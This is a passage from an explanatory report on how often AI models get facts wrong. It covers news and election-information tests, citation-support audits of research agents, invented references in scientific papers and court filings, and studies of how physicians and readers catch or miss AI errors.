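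One response contained several of the failures. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as a serious source and altered a quotation from it. Its link for the segment led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

The word "misrepresent" in the headline of EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) is too strong for the whole 45% of responses, because a response with correct facts but no sources could count towards that total. Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for readers, though they published detailed examples.

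In the BBC's own part of the test, the share of responses with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures the following July, and they describe assistants that are now well over a year old.

More recent tests have had mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive topics. But some gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three-quarters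 of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if students using an ordinary search engine did as well.

### Answers about voting

Election rules are a hard test of a model's stored facts because they differ between places and change between elections. Answers about them are easy to check against official pages.

Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, commissioned a test of seven products before the November 2026 midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers with about ten citations each. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate.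 In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Accuracy varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early.

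NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the study, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared answers from that interface and from the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

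The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, ran a smaller test with more detailed marking (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). In June 2026, its analysts asked six models questions about ten states, with web search switched on. They compared the models' answers with complete answers they had written beforehand from official sources. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November.

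| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six models | 71% | 55% |

DeepSeek relied on information from past election cycles in 20% of its English answers, even though it could search. The number and type of sources a model cited had no clear relation to its accuracy. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, cited sources very differently.

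These results probably exaggerate the problem for the average voter, because the analysts chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. They also asked each question only once and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, far below GPT-5.5, as it did in the seven-product test, though both tests are open to Anthropic's objection.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a third test, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained at least one factual error. That figure is much higher than those from the other two tests, but the three tests used different questions and standards, so none of the percentages is a general error rate for election answers.

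### Whether citations support their sentences

Readers tend to assume that a linked page supports the sentence it follows. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues ran the broadest 2026 test of this assumption. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models set up as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. A program then paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the pages and checked whether the links worked. A language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

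| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicked a link and glanced at the page would notice few of these failures. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

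An unsupported sentence may still be true, and the method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the cited page was never meant to support. A claim also fails if the judging model's verdict is uncertain. The researchers checked only 50–100 of these verdicts by hand. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found much higher rates of support, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In that paper's own tests, 3–13% of the web addresses cited were fabricated.

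Letting models search more reduced the share of their cited claims that the cited pages supported. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of 2 to 46% with a limit of 10 and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% as the limit rose from 2 to 150. The researchers attribute this to information overload. Reports based on two searches may also make simpler claims, which would explain part of the drop.

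*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors enter in three open-source research systems. These systems divide the work between several agents, each a model with its own task. One agent condenses web pages, another writes notes, and a main agent assembles the report. The researchers compared sampled sentences with the text given to the agent that wrote them. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that text did not support it, if it relied on uncited text, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

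| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying extracts from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | Not applicable | 61.6% | Not applicable |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's summarising agent combined all the pages found for a query, and most of its sentences had a problem. The main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. About 31% of those errors were statements its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The error labels are approximate because the automatic method that assigned them matched human judgement on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

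The share of fully supported claims rose by 5 points when the main agent was told not to use uncited information and was given extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a similar result. When a small research agent received more text from each source, the share of its cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. But it still cited only about 40% of the relevant evidence, because its search had not found the rest. Reading fewer pages more fully thus seems to improve citations, though it can't make up for a poor search.

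All this matters less if users don't open the links, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they do, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Whether stored facts still matter

Good evidence supports the view that documents make stored facts unimportant. The knowledgeless models answered better with documents after losing nearly all their recall. Pythia, the older model that Kusuma and colleagues tested, gave many more right answers when given the relevant training text again. GPT-5.5 scored 89% on voting rules, some of which had changed recently. On this view, developers should improve the documents and the search, and use the model to read what the search finds. The political scientist Yamil Velez similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally draw on a curated, verified database instead of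 the whole internet.

A model may still need background knowledge to search well. The questions in most of these tests name their subject, so finding a relevant page takes little such knowledge. But when a user describes a problem in everyday words, a model that doesn't know the technical term for it may search for the wrong thing, as in the MCP example.

Stored facts also help a model judge the documents it finds. A model with no stored facts about a publisher can judge a page only by its text. Gemini, for example, needed to recognise that a Radio France programme was satire, and the retrieved passages might not have said so. According to the States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit, AI platforms' election answers have become more accurate but still often draw on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones.

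Noticing an error takes background knowledge too. A model that sees only PERSON184 in place of Alan Turing's name can't notice that a passage gives the wrong birthplace for him, and one that doesn't know how Ginsburg voted has no reason to question the premise about her dissent. Current models with search are quite good at noticing well-known falsehoods. In tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model endorsed the false or misleading claims in leading questions more than 4% of the time. But those tests can't separate what the models remembered from what they found online.

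How much stored facts matter therefore depends largely on the documents. If a company's staff ask about its contracts and the system searches only the current signed versions, the model needs general knowledge mainly to understand the question and the legal language. Its stored facts about the company are more likely to do harm than good. On the open web, where old, satirical and deliberately false pages appear beside reliable ones, a model without background knowledge would be much easier to mislead. Cohen and colleagues tested retrieval only on Wikipedia, so their results don't show how well such a model would perform on the open web.

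## Records of fabricated facts in real use

Tests measure what a model produces when researchers question it, but people who use a model at work can correct its errors before they publish. The fabrications that reach scientific papers, court filings and official reports are therefore the ones that nobody caught. The largest count of these fabrications covers references in scientific papers, because a program can check whether a cited work exists.

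### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers written since 2020. Three of their four collections hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles. The check had five steps:

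1. A program extracts each reference and picks out the title.
2. It searches for the title in an index built from two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
3. A language model removes references that are probably not to academic works, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
4. The program corrects badly extracted titles and searches again, which leaves 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references.
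5. It looks up the rest in Google Scholar. It accepts a reference if the search finds the work, or finds several papers that consistently cite the same title.

A real reference can fail all five steps if it points to an obscure book or if the program misread the title. The researchers therefore took as their baseline the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use, and they attribute the excess to language models. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply.

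Suppose that 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are now. Among a million recent references, 14,000 would be unmatched, and models would have invented an estimated 4,000 of those. Any single unmatched reference would have only about a 29% chance of being invented by a model (4,000/14,000), so the audit gives no grounds for accusing any particular author. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in the same way, by comparing total deaths with the usual number for the season, without deciding who died of the heat.

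| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

About one reference in 52 on SSRN was invented, compared with one in 256 on arXiv. The monthly number for PubMed Central must be an estimate for the whole collection, because 0.27% of the sample's references for one month would be only about a tenth of that number.

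Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their monthly figures ended in August, so this total assumes that the trends continued until December. It averages about 12,200 a month, slightly below August's 12,700. If monthly additions had dropped to half of August's level for the last four months, the total would be roughly 25,000 lower. The estimate is therefore much less precise than it looks, but a total above 100,000 doesn't depend much on the projection.

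### Whether language models caused the rise

Other changes after 2022, such as a gap in the databases' coverage of new work, would also add to the excess. A technical fault like this is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the rise appeared in all four collections, which cover different fields and supply their references in different formats.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much arXiv authors had used language models from the wording of their abstracts. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same relationship held between individual papers.

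The invented references resemble errors that researchers have seen inside models. The author names in them were 22% less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than the ones named in comparable real references. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of mistake when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people.

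The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations from web pages. If they are right, many of these references came from systems that could have looked the work up. A nonexistent title must have come either from the model's own prediction or from a page that already contained it, and the audit can't show which. The first explanation is plausible because the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with bibliography entries seemed to rely on memory even when they could search.

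### Many papers with a few invented references each

The audit found that the increase in unmatched references was mostly spread across papers with a few each, rather than concentrated among a small number of careless authors with almost entirely fabricated reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN fits the pattern less well, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points, so heavily contaminated papers are a real part of the problem there.

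Spot checks are ineffective because the invented references are spread thinly across papers. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. Before 2023, the last authors of arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than the last authors of comparable papers, but by 2025 the gap had mostly closed. Papers with a single author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Larger teams may have more people who know the literature and notice a strange title, though they may also use AI differently.

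Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected with help from automated screening. They found that the estimated share of invented references in these manuscripts had reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject, and 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation. Moderation was never meant to check reference lists, so the result reflects a gap in the process more than a failure by the moderators.

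Journals removed few of the hallucinated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The share that editors missed may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are to real but obscure works that editors had no reason to delete. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of PubMed Central journals and higher in the least influential tenth. In between, they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend, so a journal's standing gives readers little protection against them.

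The estimate is too low for several reasons. The program checks only whether the title exists, so a real title with the wrong authors, year or journal usually passes. A real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it usually passes too, and Zhao and colleagues consider this the more common problem. The Google Scholar step can also accept an invented title once enough papers have copied it. The researchers found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, and they could not link these works to any real publication. An author who looks up such a reference may find an entry and conclude that the work exists.

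These percentages are not error rates for AI models, because people probably chose most of the references in the audit, and authors will have deleted some fabricated ones before submitting. That is why the percentages are so far below the fabrication rates in controlled tests, which reached 91.4% in one case.

### Court filings

Litigation is the best-documented setting for fabrications outside science. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the precedents cited against them, and when one turns out to be invented, courts often describe the error in a public decision.

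In 2025, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin began collecting decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The material in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is usually a fake citation, but he also includes other AI-generated arguments. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, although he includes some decisions in which somebody alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

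Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings listed 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. In October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert's (2026) *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to obtain, so the high US count does not necessarily mean that American lawyers are more careless than others.

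The number of cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem in court, because there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the fall may be due to delays in counting. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those added were probably for earlier quarters, whose totals can evidently still rise. Even so, 117 cases in just under eight weeks is about 200 a quarter, and it would take a very large number of late additions to reach the level of early 2026.

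Matthew Lee, a British barrister, keeps a list of UK legal cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations. In February 2025 he knew of two or three, and he expected the technology to improve so much that they would stop being a significant problem. By October 2026 his list had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Lee provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as filed by people representing themselves, a group in which he includes unrepresented companies and lawyers acting in their own cases. Lawyers and law firms account for 18%, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer, supplied more entries than any other type of court. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes errors more often, because nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI.

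The problem also affects large law firms. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, had attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations. In the cases in Charlotin's database, the people responsible had most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

The penalties vary widely. AFP reports that a judge fined one lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case after three of his filings contained fictitious or inaccurate citations, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The judge who imposed the $1,000 fine still granted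 part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

Language models can also fabricate the facts of a case. In September 2026 the Supreme Court of New Mexico fined a defence lawyer and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal. He had prepared the brief with help from ChatGPT, and it included police testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the fabrications, because a search of precedents would not have exposed them.

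### The prosecutor's non-existent precedent

Most of the people in these records were arguing a case before a judge. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), however, an invented precedent appeared in a public authority's record of why it was prosecuting a child.

The boy, whom the court anonymised, was 14 at the time of the judgment and was charged over something he allegedly did at 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to charge him in October 2025. His solicitors asked for a review in February 2026. On 21 April, a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue and wrote up the reasons. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives this chronology, based on its reading of the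 judgment.

The written reasons referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal decision called *R v J* and gave a reference number for it. The CPS sent the document on 7 October to the boy's lawyers, who found that no such decision existed. By then the false citation had been in the record for more than five months, and it had remained there after the Chief Crown Prosecutor's confirmation.

On 15 October the prosecutor said that the citation was a mistake and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had attributed to *R v J* did not appear in *R v JTB* either, and asked to add this to their challenge. If they were right, correcting the case name would not fix the citation.

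The High Court called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided that the error made no difference to the outcome. According to the reasoning quoted in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the issue was whether the principles in the written reasons were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, regardless of where the prosecutor had found them. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. They refused to let her add the argument and dismissed the rest of the challenge.

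A false source can therefore accompany a correct statement of the law. But the boy's lawyers could not have known the statement was correct until they, and then two judges, had worked through each principle without the source. If the citation had been real, they could have started by reading the case.

The judgment does not mention AI or explain how *R v J* got into the record, and the judges announced no further action over it. The case is solid evidence that an invented precedent passed an official review, but the judgment alone is only suggestive evidence about language models.

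The CPS did admit that AI had produced false citations in an earlier case, an extradition appeal. A document that the CPS prepared in 2025 cited two non-existent authorities, and a junior barrister repeated them in a second document. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, nobody noticed them when the High Court considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The junior barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did, and the next written arguments omitted them without explanation. Senior managers then reviewed 78 other cases that the same CPS lawyer had handled, according to the same article.

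### Consultants' and government reports

No opposing lawyer checks a published report, so finding its errors depends on a reader who happens to know the subject. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department on automated penalties in the welfare system. The department had already accepted and published the report when Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

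Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a system based on GPT-4o, but did not attribute the errors to that system. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. As with the prosecutor's written reasons, that may be true, but readers could not rely on the references to check the findings.

Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the US government's 2025 report on children's health did not exist, and one researcher confirmed that she had not written the paper listed under her name. Officials blamed formatting and replaced the references, but did not confirm any use of AI. Zhao and colleagues list the report as an example of hallucinated content in government. The kind of error makes that a reasonable inference, but it has not been established.

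In both cases, the publisher's review failed to establish that the cited works existed, which is about the easiest check there is, so there is little reason to assume that anyone compared the remaining references with the claims they were cited to support.

### Limits of incident records

Court databases don't record how many documents were prepared with AI, so they can't show how often such documents contain fabrications. If people had filed 100,000 of them, the 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of the total. With ten million, the share would be 0.02%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the number of cases fits both Charlotin's view that there are few and a much more worrying one. That number may also rise because more people use AI or judges have become more alert, even if models haven't become worse. The scientific audit avoids part of this problem because it counts all references, but it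 can't show how many of them a model wrote.

The records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. A judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a real case doesn't support an argument requires reading it, and the two sides may disagree about what it decided. Outdated figures, wrong dates and slightly altered quotations are even less likely to be recorded. If better tools have reduced invented cases while inaccurate summaries of real cases have become more common, the database could show an improvement that is partly a change in the type of error. Errors that a party corrects before the hearing, or that appear in lower courts with unpublished decisions, may never be counted.

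Some entries may wrongly attribute fabrications to AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the cases came from.

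A commercial tracker of AI incidents, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented failures and named generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the tracker's summary accurately reported the denial, which contradicted that classification. It also notes that the denial doesn't rule out AI use. As quoted, the denial covers only the writing of the passage, and the lawyer could have unknowingly taken the cases from a search engine's AI summary, so the tracker should have listed the system as "unknown".

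Lee handles this better. He describes his entries as confirmed, suspected or disputed, and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI, so his total of 100 can't be taken as the number of British AI hallucinations. People invented and garbled citations before language models existed. The audit of scientific papers needed a baseline for that reason, but no court database has one.

Even when AI is clearly responsible, the error may not come from facts stored in a model's parameters. Legal research tools that retrieve documents also produce false citations, as the Stanford test found, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a 2026 federal appeal, *United States v. Farris*, as a real example. Court decisions seldom record whether the tool had searched, which passages it found, or what the user had asked. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the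 model guessed a fake citation from its parameters, misread a search result or copied someone else's fabrication, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

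## Studies of people and organisations that check answers

An organisation can tolerate some wrong answers if its staff reliably catch them. The invented references and precedents that reached journals and courts show that checking sometimes fails, but not how often. Researchers can measure the failure rate in experiments because they know in advance which answers are wrong.

### What readers infer from the wording

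In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from the text alone whether a model's answers are right. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from exams and a trivia quiz, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

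The researchers calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75–0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59–0.60, where guessing would score 0.5, because the explanations did not convey the information about errors that the token probabilities contained. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

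The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Some expressed certainty, while others included "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were more confident when the explanations sounded more certain. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across all three models, readers trusted the long explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

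Yona and colleagues want models to word their answers to match their internal confidence, which helps only if readers respond to the wording. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this match by keeping only the responses whose wording about confidence fit the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates of the models' accuracy were closer to the real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

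But the readers' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs a source or some expertise to find a better one. The experiments used old models and deliberately included many hard questions, so 37–50% of the model's answers were wrong, a much higher share than most users would see.

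### Professionals given wrong advice

Professionals have the expertise that these readers lacked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

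The physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Only three of their six cases came with flawed advice, so the gap on those three was probably about twice as large, or 23 points for diagnostic reasoning.

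The trial had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its normal level.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

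| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list clearly improved scores.

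When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25–31% of cases with the plain format, 30% with the reasoning, and 63–80% with the list. Some of them would have made that mistake without GPT-4, so the rates at which they followed its advice are lower than these figures.

Part of the benefit of the reasoning may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoning still helped after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

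Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. People who check a model's answers therefore need to keep the right ones as well as catch the wrong ones.

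These experiments all involve health professionals working on short cases, so the percentages don't apply directly to a lawyer reviewing a long brief or an analyst reviewing a report. The lawyer and the analyst have many more statements to check, but can often look up the source of each one.

### Warnings, highlights and sources

Some interventions help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Again, three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4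 to 13.9). The benefit could be quite small, and the trial can't show whether it came from the benchmark figure or the ratings.

Highlighting doubtful sentences also helped in a small experiment reported in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people each answered quiz questions about 80 AI-generated texts, using four displays. The texts described fictional companies, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and participants could open the source documents with one click.

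| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly beat no highlighting, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. An organisation that chooses a checking tool by asking staff which one they like may therefore pay for features that don't help them find errors.

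The highlights were unusually accurate. GPT-5 had flagged all 104 contradicted or unsupported sentences and only 19 of the 501 supported ones. It had also written the texts and their deliberate errors, which may have made the errors easier to detect. When Kamei and colleagues swapped the labels in a follow-up test, people answered fewer questions correctly.

Highlighting may also lead readers to assume that somebody has checked the unhighlighted text, a risk that *SpanUQ* (2026) describes. The risk is greatest when the highlights depend on whether a model's repeated answers agree, because that check misses errors like Mistral's about the publisher of Harry Potter.

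People seem to check answers more reliably with source text than with a model's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers extracted from three science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People given the paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. People given the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more answers and missed more errors.

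The prompt asked the model to justify each answer, so a neutral explanation might have done less harm. These participants were also not experts, whereas the radiologists who benefited from step-by-step reasoning could check it against years of training. Irons and colleagues suggest using the full source for complicated answers, since a few paragraphs may leave out something important.

### When a check is worth its cost

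A model that is right about most facts can still be likely to make at least one error in a long report. If a report contains 40 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. For a 95% chance of a report with no errors, each claim would need about a 99.87% chance of being right.

A checker who catches 80% of the errors and introduces none would reduce the error rate per claim from 2% to 0.4%. The chance that a report with 40 claims is error-free would then be 0.996⁴⁰, or about 85%. In practice errors often occur together, for example when a model misreads a document and bases several claims on it. More reports would be entirely correct than this calculation suggests, but the faulty ones would contain more errors.

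Whether to check a particular claim depends on four quantities: the probability p that it is wrong, the probability d that the check detects the error, the loss L if the error gets through, and the cost c of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

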